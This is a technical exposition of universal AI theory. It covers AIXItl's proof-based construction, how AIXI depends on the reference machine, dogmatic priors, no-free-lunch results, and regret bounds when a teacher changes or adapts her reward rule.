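No computer can calculate either ranking exactly. Hutter first considered restricting the mixture to environments whose programs have at most $l$ bits and run for at most $t$ steps. But the agent would still have to examine every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. With ten possible actions, ten possible percepts and a horizon of ten cycles, there are $10^{20}$ such sequences. In chess, Hutter's guarantee for this agent covers only opponents that search by brute force within a limited time, and he notes that such opponents play very poorly.

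AIXItl restricts the policies instead. Each competing program outputs an action and a number $w$ in every cycle. The number is its claim, an estimate of the reward it would collect under the full mixture $\xi$ if it stayed in control. A program could win every comparison by outputting an enormous claim, so Hutter admits only programs that provably never overstate their value:

$$w_p(h) \le V^p_\xi(h) \quad \text{for every history } h$$

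Hutter calls such a program a valid approximation. The right-hand side is incomputable, but a program can find lower bounds for it. Hutter leaves out the constant that would make the weights add up to one, so $V^p_\xi(h)$ is a sum over all environment programs that reproduce the history. Each term is the environment program's weight times the reward $p$ would collect in that environment. Since rewards are never negative, any part of the sum is a lower bound for the whole.

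Suppose $p$ finds a 10-bit environment program that fits the history and in which $p$ would collect 5 units of reward. It can then safely claim $5/1024$. If it also finds a 12-bit program in which it would collect 8 units, it can add $8/4096$ and claim $7/1024$. With more computing time, it can find more environments and raise its claim further.

AIXItl works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, it generates every binary string of length $l_P$ and checks whether the string is a proof, in a fixed formal logic, that some program is a valid approximation. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof.
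2. It discards all programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. It gives each remaining program $t$ steps of computing time per cycle. If a program exceeds the limit, AIXItl stops it, sets its claim to 0 and substitutes an arbitrary action.
4. In each cycle, it runs all these programs on the actual history. A program can reuse what it stored on its work tape in earlier cycles.
5. It performs the action of the program with the highest claim, receives the next percept, and returns to step 4.

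A different program may win in each cycle, so a program often has to continue what another one started. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game midway, which is usually very difficult. Replacing a player with a better one between games causes no such problem.

### What the AIXItl theorem proves

Hutter defines an effective intelligence order for the theorem. A program is effectively more or equally intelligent than another if its claim is at least as high as the other's after every history. AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than every program that has at most $l$ bits, needs at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of length at most $l_P$ that it is a valid approximation.

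The theorem follows almost immediately from the construction, because AIXItl adopts the highest claim in each cycle, so no other claim can exceed the one it adopts.

AIXItl's computation time per cycle is of order $2^l \cdot t$. If $l$ is 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, AIXItl may have to run about $10^{30}$ programs in every cycle. The setup takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, which is much longer because a proof about a program has to contain the program, so the limit on proof length, $l_P$, is typically far larger than $l$. With $l_P = 1{,}000$, the setup takes about $10^{307}$ steps. Hibbard cites an estimate by Seth Lloyd that the universe has performed at most $10^{120}$ elementary operations in its history.

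The theorem also does not imply that AIXItl collects the most reward. Suppose program A would earn 90 units from a teacher and program B would earn 30. A has no method for deriving a lower bound on its value, so it outputs a claim of 0. B can prove a small positive claim, so AIXItl follows B.

Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high claims. He doubts that a program above a certain complexity could choose good actions without some process of justification, but he concedes that this process may not yield a usable estimate of $V^p_\xi$. Some valid programs may also have no proof of their validity, or only a very long one. Even an exact claim would describe value under $\xi$, which may differ greatly from value in the true environment.

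Each proof shows that a program never overstates $V^p_\xi$, a fixed objective defined as the expected sum of the rewards in the percepts. If a teacher changes her reward rule, the proofs remain valid because they cover every possible history, and the programs calculate new claims from the new rewards. If a designer replaced the sum of rewards with another quantity, the old proofs would no longer be relevant, and AIXItl would have to repeat its setup with a new definition of a valid approximation.

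Hutter expects AIXItl to behave like AIXI "in some sense" as $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ grow without limit. The qualification is necessary because, as *On the Computability of AIXI* shows, no computable procedure converges to AIXI's choices for an infinite horizon and Hutter's original definition of value. One difficulty is determining whether two actions have exactly the same value. With a modified definition of value, a procedure exists that converges to an agent whose value is within any chosen margin of the optimum. It can give a preliminary answer at any time, but nobody can know when the answer has become good enough.

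*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) presents a family of agents called UCAI, which have no fixed limit on program length and can model an environment with any computation from a broad class of computations that always terminate. The paper calls them more powerful than AIXItl because they cover a larger class of environments, but this does not imply that they would earn more reward in any given environment.

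### The hash-function game

The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game that AIXItl might lose because its programs have to prove their claims. In each round, the agent receives a random-looking 512-bit string $h$ and presses button 0 or button 1. It then receives a 256-bit string $s$ whose SHA512 hash is $h$. Button 1 always pays a dollar and button 0 pays nothing.

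Computing $h$ from $s$ is easy, but finding $s$ from $h$ would require an infeasible search. The agent does not need to find $s$, since it can press 1 every time. The game also follows a fixed rule, unlike Eliezer Yudkowsky's challenge, in which the agent faces a copy of itself.

The best explanation of the agent's history is a short rule with one random $s$ per round. It must also explain the latest $h$, for which the agent has not yet received an $s$. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can check all $2^{256}$ possible strings to confirm that a suitable $s$ exists. According to the post, AIXI should therefore press 1 most of the time, but the post offers no proof.

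AIXItl's programs do not have enough time to do this search. Their claims must be valid after every history, including histories in which the latest string is not the hash of anything. A program therefore cannot count the best explanation towards its claim. It has to rely on explanations that apply the hash rule to all past rounds and treat the latest string as an exception. Such explanations may treat the current reward as an exception too. Under one, button 1 is rewarded as usual, and under another, button 0 is rewarded this time.

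At the end of the round, the agent receives $s$, and the round turns out to have been ordinary. But the next round begins with a new unexplained string, and the same two explanations are available again. The post argues that if the second explanation has the shorter program, AIXItl may press 0 in every round and never learn from its losses.

A commenter objected that the relation between $h$ and $s$ has nothing to do with the relation between button and reward. On this view, AIXItl would also have to fail if both strings were random noise. The commenter overlooked a difference between the two games. In a game with noise, an explanation can treat every string as noise, including the latest one. An explanation in which the reward changes only in the current round then needs extra bits to identify that round. In the hash game, both explanations already need these bits, so the bits don't make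 either explanation longer than the other.

The argument still does not show that AIXItl fails. If the rewards in all later rounds are the same under both explanations, AIXItl's choice depends on which has more weight. The explanation in which button 1 gives its usual reward needs an exception only for the string, while the other explanation also has to change the reward. On most machines, that explanation should therefore have a longer program, and AIXItl would press button 1. The post says only that its program may be shorter in some programming language.

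Its more convincing point is that the relative weight of the two explanations hardly changes no matter how many rounds the agent plays, so even after a million rounds, AIXItl's choice still depends on the machine that defines program length.

More computing time would remove the problem. Hutter discusses a similar case in which AIXItl has to decrypt messages encoded with a public key. In theory, given a long enough setup, it could break the key once and then decrypt every later message. One calculation is not enough in the hash game because each round uses a new string. The programs would need enough time to search about $10^{77}$ strings per cycle, or enough length to store the results.

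If AIXItl failed in this game, that would not contradict Hutter's theorem, which only requires AIXItl to match the reward that a program can prove it will earn. A program that always presses 1 is very short and earns every dollar, but it cannot prove that it will.

### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

AIXI's preferences and its intelligence score also depend on the machine that defines program length. In prediction, the choice of machine changes the maximum number of errors only by a constant.

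Hibbard shows that the choice of universal machine can be decisive for intelligence scores. He takes an arbitrary environment $\mu$ and constructs a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" computes $\mu$, while all programs for other environments start with a long string of zeros. With eleven zeros, these other environments together have a weight of at most $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. An agent's score is then almost exactly half its value in $\mu$, even though the measure still covers every computable environment.

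Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of machine can also ruin AIXI's behavior. In one of their examples, the agent has two actions and a lifetime of $m$ cycles. Every program on their machine begins with $m$ extra bits, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps the two actions in one of the cycles. Since all patterns of swaps have the same weight, both actions always have the same expected results. Every policy is therefore optimal under the mixture, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. This machine is very artificial, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and a longer lifetime would require a different machine.

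The dogmatic prior is more troubling. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever. They then define a new mixture:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, since every computable environment has some weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent gives $\nu$ a probability of about 99%. If it deviates from $\pi$, it gets no reward in $\nu$ and at most 1 in any other environment, so the expected value of deviating is less than 0.01. If the expected value of continuing with $\pi$ under $\xi$ is above 0.01, continuing is the only optimal choice.

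The agent cannot correct this belief through experience, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions as long as it follows $\pi$, so the probability of $\nu$ stays at 99%. Suppose a teacher gives an idle agent a reward of 0.3 per cycle and offers 0.9 for useful work. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior in favor of idleness would never try the work, even if the teacher announced the offer in its observations. The theorem would stop applying only if she made idleness look almost worthless.

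A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI perform worse than chance. If AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, random guessing yields 0.5 per bit on average, but such a prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. This doesn't happen to an agent that plans just one cycle ahead, because the prospect of losing later rewards has no effect on it. Bayesian agents restricted to ergodic Markov decision processes can also escape dogmatic priors if their horizon grows without limit.

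These constructions show that the Legg–Hutter score depends heavily on the machine:

- An AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another.
- For any given AIXI, there is a measure on which it scores almost 0 while the best agent scores almost 1. Most of the weight goes to a heaven-and-hell environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell.
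- Any computable policy, even doing nothing, is almost the most intelligent one on some measure.

Even with a fixed machine, a very limited agent can get a score close to AIXI's. Leike and Hutter consider a table that lists AIXI's actions for every history up to a certain length, after which the agent repeats one arbitrary action forever. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the rewards after the first thousand cycles have a total weight of about 0.00004. A table covering those thousand cycles would be enormous but finite, and the agent's score would differ from AIXI's by no more than that weight.

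Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in one. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. $\pi$ does better in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only needs to store a finite history and one action.

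Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, with no optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the machine. A dogmatic AIXI that never tries anything new satisfies the same definitions of Bayes-optimality and highest intelligence as any other AIXI, each relative to its own mixture, so these properties alone give no reason to expect good behavior. Their theorems do not show that AIXI behaves badly with an ordinary machine.

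One proposal for excluding the bad machines is to require that the new machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs. But with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a seven-bit program is enough to run the standard machine on the dogmatic one, and the program for the opposite direction is also short if the standard machine and the policy $\pi$ are simple. The proposal also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines from the lengths of the programs that machines use to simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

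Genewein and colleagues defend the preference for simple environments as mathematically motivated, but they also consider choosing a machine that favors environments relevant to us. The resulting agent could be better suited to human teachers, although its optimality would depend on someone's judgement about which environments matter.

### Hibbard's no-free-lunch result

Hibbard also asks what happens if an intelligence measure has no preference for simple environments. He replaces Turing machines with finite state machines, each defined by a table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for every state and action. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight, and no machine ever returns to a previous state. He proves that every agent then has the same intelligence, equal to the average of the possible rewards, which is 1/2 if rewards are either 0 or 1.

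This is because for every machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is another that is identical except that it gives 0 for it. An agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches the state, and it can never use what it learns there, because the state does not recur. The two machines have equal weight, so the expected reward is the same whatever the agent does.

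Hibbard argues that the condition on states is realistic because, by the second law of thermodynamics, the physical universe never returns exactly to an earlier state if an irreversible process is always occurring somewhere. The equal weights are less realistic, because they make the past useless for predicting the future. Under them, a teacher who has rewarded the same action a thousand times is as likely to stop rewarding it in the next cycle as to continue. No agent can be better than others at adapting to changes in reward if every possible change is equally likely.

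The result does not apply directly to the Legg–Hutter measure, which gives simple environments more weight and so lets agents learn from regularities. Hibbard uses the result to argue that a useful measure needs some preference for simple environments. He objects that Legg and Hutter leave the choice of machine too open, although he acknowledges that they warned of its influence and discussed limiting the machine's complexity.

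His alternative is to write environments in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few very simple environments from dominating the score. The maximum keeps the number of environments finite, so harder ones can have more weight than easier ones. Actions and observations would be numbers, so the agent could usually predict an action's results from those of similar actions.

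### Goertzel's summary and his later measure

In 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel explained the two agents in a mailing-list discussion, parts of which Hutter later reproduced on his website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. Goertzel considers definitions of intelligence as maximising some quantity while interacting with a changing environment. He writes that, given "some particular behavior-based maximization criterion", AIXI is intelligent by that criterion. He adds that AIXItl is then provably as intelligent as any other program up to a given length, apart from a constant factor and an added constant.

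Goertzel's summary correctly treats the criterion, which for AIXI is total reward, as chosen in advance. If the criterion is different, the summary describes a different agent. It does not cover an agent whose criterion changes during its lifetime.

The summary also overstates Hutter's result for AIXItl. It omits the limit on computing time per cycle and the requirement that a program's claims have a short proof. Without the proof requirement, "as intelligent as any other program" suggests that AIXItl earns at least as much reward as any other program, which Hutter did not prove. The two constants concern computing time, and Goertzel warns that they may make AIXItl useless in practice. He also describes the algorithm as picking the best program and running it, but AIXItl makes a new choice in every cycle.

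In the same discussion, Goertzel defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. In 2010, he proposed a formal measure that assigns weights to both goals and environments. Legg and Hutter treat goals as part of the environment, which expresses them through rewards, so AIXI can pursue many goals while its objective remains the same. In Goertzel's measure, the goal is a separate variable, and an agent that is ideal for one maximisation criterion need not do well when given another. The ranking of agents would then depend on the weights of the goals as well as those of the environments.

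## A teacher who changes the rule for giving reward

Hutter's theorems treat the true environment $\mu$ as a single fixed law, and a human teacher who changes her mind can still satisfy this assumption. In Hutter's model, the environment is everything outside the agent, including the teacher's memory and her reasons for revising her judgement. If a program can simulate how she revises it, her whole course of teaching is one environment in AIXI's class, and AIXI remains Bayes-optimal. Whether AIXI also learns to earn the reward she offers depends on the kind of change and on how much reward a wrong action loses.

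### How a changing rule becomes one fixed environment

Let $s_k$ be the teacher's state at the start of cycle $k$, meaning the reward rule she currently uses and everything she remembers. Two procedures describe her behavior. $R$ gives the reward, and $U$ updates her state at the end of the cycle:

$$r_k = R(s_k, a_k, o_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = U(s_k, a_k, o_k, r_k)$$

Her rule can be different in every cycle. But $s_1$, $R$ and $U$ stay the same, so we can calculate $s_2$ from the events of the first cycle, $s_3$ from those of the first two, and so on. The history $h$ therefore determines her state, and we can replace $s_k$ in the first equation:

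$$r_k = \rho(h, a_k, o_k)$$

The function $\rho$ never changes, although it may return different rewards for the same action at different times.

For example, a teacher might give a reward of 1 for action A until the agent has chosen it ten times in a row, then reward only B until the agent has chosen B ten times in a row, and keep alternating forever. Her rule keeps changing in response to the agent, but a short program can compute every reward by reading the history from the start and tracking which action she currently rewards. An agent that knows this program gets a reward of 1 in every cycle.

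If the teacher makes some of her decisions at random, $\rho$ gives probabilities instead of a definite reward. Outside influences on her, such as a conversation with a colleague, are also part of the environment, and $\rho$ accounts for them with probabilities too.

Research on online learning, where an algorithm makes a series of decisions against an adversary, uses the same device. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) let the adversary prepare all its loss functions before the game begins, but each function takes the player's entire sequence of actions as input. They call this entirely equivalent to the usual description, in which the adversary chooses each function during the game.

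The proof of Bayes-optimality makes no assumption about how $\rho$ behaves, so it covers all these teachers. AIXI's predictions also become accurate for the actions it takes, but this may take longer, because the program that describes a changeable teacher is usually longer than one that describes a constant teacher. Specifying one reversal at an arbitrary point in the first million cycles takes about 20 extra bits, which add about 7 to Solomonoff's bound on the total squared prediction error.

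A short program can describe reversals that happen at regular intervals, however long they continue. If the teacher keeps reversing her rule at arbitrary times forever, no finite program can specify all those times. A program can still describe the reversals as random, but then even AIμ cannot predict when they will happen.

### A reversal that costs one reward

Suppose an agent has a lifetime of 100 cycles and considers only two teachers possible. The first, with a weight of 0.9, always gives a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for action B. The second, with a weight of 0.1, does the same until cycle 50 and then reverses her rule.

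During the first 50 cycles, both teachers give the same rewards, so the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The agent chooses A each time and collects a total reward of 50. In cycle 51, the expected reward is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Either action would reveal which teacher the agent has, so it has no reason to accept B's lower expected reward to find out, and it chooses A again.

If the reversal is real, the agent receives a reward of 0. Only the second teacher could have given this reward, so her weight rises to 1, and the agent chooses B in the remaining 49 cycles. It earns 99 in total, while AIμ, whose model includes the reversal from the start, earns 100. An agent that never changed its behavior would earn 50.

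The agent's loss is no larger if the reversal initially has a weight of one in a million, because a single observation that is impossible under the first teacher rules her out. AIXI's mixture also contains other explanations for a missing reward, such as a teacher who makes an exception for one cycle, so AIXI might need a few more cycles to adapt.

The agent loses so little reward from the reversal because it notices the change without having to experiment. Other changes don't affect the reward the agent usually gets. Suppose A always gives 0.5, while B gives 0 through cycle 50. In an environment with weight $w$, B gives 1 from cycle 51 on, and in the alternative it keeps giving 0. An agent that keeps choosing A receives 0.5 in both cases.

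Trying B in cycle 51 costs 0.5 if nothing has changed. If the teacher has changed her rule, the agent gains an extra 0.5 in each of the last 50 cycles, or 25 in total. The trial is therefore worthwhile if

$$25\,w > 0.5\,(1-w),$$

which is true if $w$ is above roughly 2%. If $w$ is 1%, the agent never tries B, like the earlier agent with the two levers, and if the change is real, it earns 50 instead of 75.

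### A teacher who stops paying

In both examples, the agent can return to its old action after a bad trial. Now suppose that A earns 0.5 as long as the teacher gives any reward. With weight $p$, the teacher is generous and always gives 1 for B. Otherwise, she is strict and permanently stops giving reward as soon as the agent chooses B. The agent again has 100 cycles.

Choosing A forever earns 50 with either teacher. Choosing B at once earns 100 from the generous teacher and nothing from the strict one, so its expected value is $100p$. Waiting doesn't help, because the results of A contain no information about B. The agent therefore tries B only if $p$ is greater than 0.5.

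- If $p = 0.6$ and the teacher is strict, the agent chooses B and earns 0, while AIμ earns 50.
- If $p = 0.4$ and the teacher is generous, the agent chooses A forever and earns 50, while AIμ earns 100.

The agent is Bayes-optimal in both cases, and a longer lifetime would not reduce the proportion of reward it loses. No policy is self-optimizing for both teachers. To approach the best average reward with the generous teacher, a policy has to choose B early, with a probability that approaches 1 as the lifetime grows. The two teachers behave identically until it chooses B, so it will choose B just as early with the strict teacher and earn an average of almost 0 instead of 0.5.

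For AIXI, $p$ depends on the lengths of programs. If these two teachers were the only ones and the strict teacher's program were one bit longer, the generous teacher would have a weight of 2/3, and AIXI would choose B. If the strict teacher's program were one bit shorter, the generous teacher would have a weight of 1/3, and AIXI would choose A. A different universal machine could easily change the lengths by one bit.

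The teacher can help by giving the agent information before it acts. Suppose $p$ is 0.6, and the agent expects a strict teacher to issue a warning about B with a probability of 0.9 and a generous one to do so with a probability of 0.2. After a warning, the probability that she is generous falls to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.25,$$

and the agent keeps choosing A. Hutter makes a related point about bounds that grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment. They can still be useful if the agent's early percepts contain most of the information about the environment, because only the remaining complexity then matters. The information can come in any form, but here it has to arrive before the agent chooses B.

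### Bounds for rewards that drift

Learning theorists usually obtain guarantees by limiting how much the rewards can change or how they can depend on the agent's past. They measure success by regret, which is a comparison policy's total reward minus the agent's. If regret grows more slowly than the number of cycles $T$, the agent's average reward per cycle approaches or exceeds that of the comparison policy. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the choice of comparison policy as much as on the size of the bound.

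Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, study a bandit with $K$ arms whose expected rewards may change in every cycle. Let $m_t^i$ be the expected reward of arm $i$ in cycle $t$. The total change must stay within a variation budget $V_T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_i \big| m_t^i - m_{t+1}^i \big| \le V_T$$

The rewards may drift slowly or jump a few times, as long as the largest changes in each cycle add up to at most $V_T$, but they must not depend on which arms the agent has pulled. The comparison policy is a dynamic oracle, which picks the arm with the highest expected reward in each cycle.

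Besbes and colleagues prove that the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

$$(K V_T)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3},$$

up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of $K$. With two arms, a budget of 4 and a million cycles, this is about 20,000 if we ignore constant factors, so the agent misses about 2% of a reward unit per cycle. If the expected rewards never changed, the corresponding figure would be of order $\sqrt{T}$, or about 1,000.

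The proof that no policy can do better divides the agent's lifetime into batches of $b$ cycles. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm has an expected reward of $1/2 + \varepsilon$, and every other arm has an expected reward of $1/2$. Distinguishing this difference from noise takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{b}$, the batch ends before the agent can reliably identify the better arm. The agent then loses about $\sqrt{b}$ per batch and about $T/\sqrt{b}$ in total.

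Shorter batches increase the loss but use more of the variation budget. There are about $T/b$ changes of size $1/\sqrt{b}$, which add up to $T/b^{3/2}$. Setting this equal to $V_T$ gives $b = (T/V_T)^{2/3}$ and a total loss of order $V_T^{1/3} T^{2/3}$.

Besbes and colleagues reach this rate, up to the logarithmic factor, with a policy called Rexp3. It runs an older algorithm, Exp3, which gives each arm a weight, favors arms with high weights, and occasionally tries the others. After each batch, Rexp3 discards the weights and starts again. In the example with a million cycles, it would restart about every 4,400 cycles. Longer batches would give it more data about each arm, but more of that data would be out of date.

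If the variation budget grows in proportion to $T$, regret does too, and no policy can approach the oracle's average reward. In simulations with two arms and a budget proportional to $T^{0.9}$, Rexp3's regret already grew almost linearly. With a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3.

The result also provides another class of environments to which Hutter's self-optimizing theorem applies, namely all computable bandits whose changes stay within a common budget that grows more slowly than $T$. The theorem needs a class with at least one self-optimizing policy, and Rexp3 is such a policy here because its regret per cycle tends to zero in all of these bandits. An agent with a mixture over this class is therefore self-optimizing too, even though the rewards keep changing. AIXI's own mixture also contains teachers who set traps, so the theorem still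 does not apply to AIXI.

### Bounds that do not require a known budget

Rexp3 requires the variation budget as an input to set the length of its batches. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, achieve the best possible order of regret under such a budget with three variants of another standard method, which picks the arm with the highest plausible expected reward. One variant resets periodically, one uses only recent rewards, and one gives older rewards less weight.

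A human teacher is unlikely to say in advance how often she will change the rule for giving reward. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, present a method, MASTER, that doesn't need this information. It runs several copies of an existing learning algorithm that works well when little changes, scheduling them at random for different lengths of time. The agent always follows the active copy with the shortest schedule. Short runs detect large changes quickly, and longer runs can detect smaller ones. MASTER restarts when it detects a change.

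In Wei and Luo's model, the environment chooses a reward function for each round before learning begins. The function gives the expected reward of every policy the agent might use in that round, and the comparison is with the best policy for each round separately. Let $L$ be one more than the number of times the function changes, and let $V$ be the total amount of change. In most of the settings they study, MASTER's regret is of order

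$$\min\big\{\sqrt{L T},\; V^{1/3} T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\big\},$$

ignoring logarithms and factors such as the number of actions. A teacher who completely reverses her rule three times in a million rounds has $L = 4$ and $V = 3$. The first expression is then 2,000 and the second is about 15,000, so the bound is of order 2,000. Neither expression could have a better order even if the agent knew $L$ and $V$ in advance.

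These bounds leave out constant factors, which can be decisive in practice. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) compares MASTER with other algorithms for bandits whose rewards change.

Wei and Luo also cover Markov decision processes. If the process has no resets, they require it to be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. MASTER also needs an upper limit on how long getting from one state to another can take, unless it is given $L$ and $V$. Another version of the method needs none of this information, but has additional regret of order $T^{3/4}$, about 32,000 in a million cycles.

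Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) also studied an agent in a Markov decision process. Here the rewards change, possibly in the most damaging way, but the transitions between states stay the same. According to Arora and colleagues, the agent also learns what the reward would have been in every state, which is much more than AIXI observes. Later versions removed this advantage, but they either gave only asymptotic rates or required stronger assumptions about the transitions.

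Work on this problem mostly uses static regret, which compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole period, chosen with hindsight. In a bandit, that policy is to always pull the best single arm. Even if an adversary sets the rewards, algorithms such as Exp3 have static regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, however much the rewards vary. But the comparison policy may do badly. If a teacher rewards only A in the first half of the agent's life and only B in the second, the best single arm gets half the reward that the dynamic oracle gets.

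### Regret when the teacher reacts to the agent

If the teacher responds to the agent's actions, ordinary regret becomes misleading. Let $r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the reward in cycle $t$ after the agent has taken the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. Ordinary regret compares the agent with a fixed action $y$ as follows:

$$\max_y \; \mathbf{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, r_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, y) - r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t) \,\big]$$

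The first term is the reward for taking action $y$ in cycle $t$ after the agent's actual past. It describes an impossible situation, as Arora and colleagues point out, in which the agent secretly plays $y$ throughout while the adversary reacts to its original actions. They propose policy regret instead, which compares the agent with what would have happened if it had really taken $y$ from the start:

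$$\max_y \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y, \dots, y) \;-\; \mathbf{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

Policy regret and ordinary regret are the same if the teacher ignores the agent's past actions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) agrees that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation if she takes them into account, and considers whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret.

They can conflict, as a simple example shows. In each cycle, the agent does either a thorough job or a quick one. The teacher gives a reward of 0.7 if the previous job was thorough and 0.1 if it was quick, and a quick job immediately adds 0.2. An agent that always does thorough work receives 0.7 per cycle, while one that always does quick work receives 0.3.

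Yet the second agent, which does quick jobs, has no ordinary regret, because given its actual past, a thorough job would have earned 0.1 instead of 0.3. The first agent, which does thorough jobs, has an ordinary regret of 0.2 per cycle, because a secret quick job would have earned 0.9. Policy regret is instead zero for the first agent and 0.4 per cycle for the second.

Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Suppose an agent chooses action $y$ in the first cycle with probability $p > 0$. If its first action is $y$, the teacher gives no reward from the second cycle on; otherwise the teacher gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. Over $T$ cycles, the agent receives about $pT$ less reward on average than an agent that always takes some other action. With $k$ actions, at least one has a probability of $1/k$ or more,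 so for any agent there is a teacher who makes this loss at least about $T/k$.

This is essentially Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, with a separate worst teacher for each agent. The teacher only has to observe the agent's first action and needs no access to its program during the game. The agent's ordinary regret is zero because every action yields the same reward from the second cycle on. The theorem is also stronger than a comparison with AIμ would be, since the agent fails to match even a policy that repeats one action forever.

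### Teachers with a limited memory

The situation improves if the teacher's reward depends only on the current action and the $m$ actions before it. Arora and colleagues modify an existing algorithm so that it repeats each chosen action for a block of cycles and learns only from the block's average reward. If the block is longer than the teacher's memory, most of the rewards in it depend only on the repeated action.

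Suppose the original algorithm has an ordinary regret of $\sqrt{J}$ after $J$ decisions, and the teacher remembers the last 10 actions. In a million cycles with blocks of 100, the algorithm makes 10,000 decisions, one per block. Its ordinary regret is then 100 blocks' worth of reward, or 10,000. Rewards in the first 10 cycles of each block may still depend on actions from the previous block, which adds up to 100,000 more. The bound on policy regret is therefore about 110,000, or 11% of the maximum reward.

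For bandits, policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, so the average regret per round tends to zero. The modified algorithm doesn't need to know $m$, but the bound is proportional to $m+1$, so it is too loose to be useful when the teacher remembers actions for years.

One could also treat such a teacher as a Markov decision process in which each possible sequence of recent actions is a state. But typical regret bounds for Markov decision processes grow with the number of states, and with two actions and a memory of 20 cycles there are about a million states.

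A limited memory allows the agent to recover from its mistakes. Arora and colleagues compare their assumption with a 2008 result by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved that an agent can asymptotically learn environments that permit rapid recovery. Hutter had earlier proposed a similar property. In an environment he called "forgetful", the influence of any fixed initial part of the history eventually disappears. He listed this among several properties that might help prove bounds for AIXI.

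An agent with small policy regret may still do poorly, because the comparison policy repeats a single action. For example, suppose a teacher with a memory of one cycle gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent switches between A and B, and 0 whenever it repeats an action. An agent that always chooses A has no policy regret, because always choosing B would get just as little reward. AIμ would alternate and get a reward of 1 in almost every cycle.

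### What each result compares the agent with

The table below applies the four comparisons to the agents in the first and last of the 100-cycle examples. The first example, in which the teacher reverses her rule after cycle 50, has one column. The last has two, one for an agent that tries B with the strict teacher and one for an agent that never tries B with the generous teacher.

| Comparison policy | Reversal (agent earns 99) | Strict teacher (agent earns 0) | Generous teacher (agent earns 50) |
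|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed action, while the teacher reacts to the agent's actual past | 50 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Best fixed action, with the teacher reacting to that action | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Best action in each cycle, for rewards that do not depend on past actions | 100 | Not applicable | 100 |
| AIμ, which knows the teacher | 100 | 50 | 100 |

With the strict teacher, ordinary regret is only 0.5, although the agent has lost everything. In the reversal example, the agent earns almost twice as much as the best fixed action, so its static regret is negative. An agent that does well against a fixed action may therefore still earn far less than AIμ would, and one that does poorly may have fallen into a trap that no agent could have foreseen.

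Hutter discusses a similar difference in prediction. Methods that combine the advice of experts work in any environment, but their guarantees compare them only with those experts. The universal predictor competes with every other predictor, but only on average and only if the environment is computable. Hutter concedes that it seems "philosophically less compromising" to restrict the strategies than to make assumptions about the environment, but he believed the expert approach could not be extended to active agents. The theorem about adaptive adversaries supports him if the teacher's memory is unlimited. The result for limited memory shows that a partial extension is possible.

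The comparisons also treat regular changes differently. If a teacher reverses her rule every thousand cycles for a million cycles, $L$ is 1,000, and Wei and Luo's bound is about 32,000. The bound would be the same if that many reversals came at irregular intervals. Because a Bayesian agent treats the changes as part of a single law, it can foresee each reversal once it has recognized the pattern, and it then loses nothing more.

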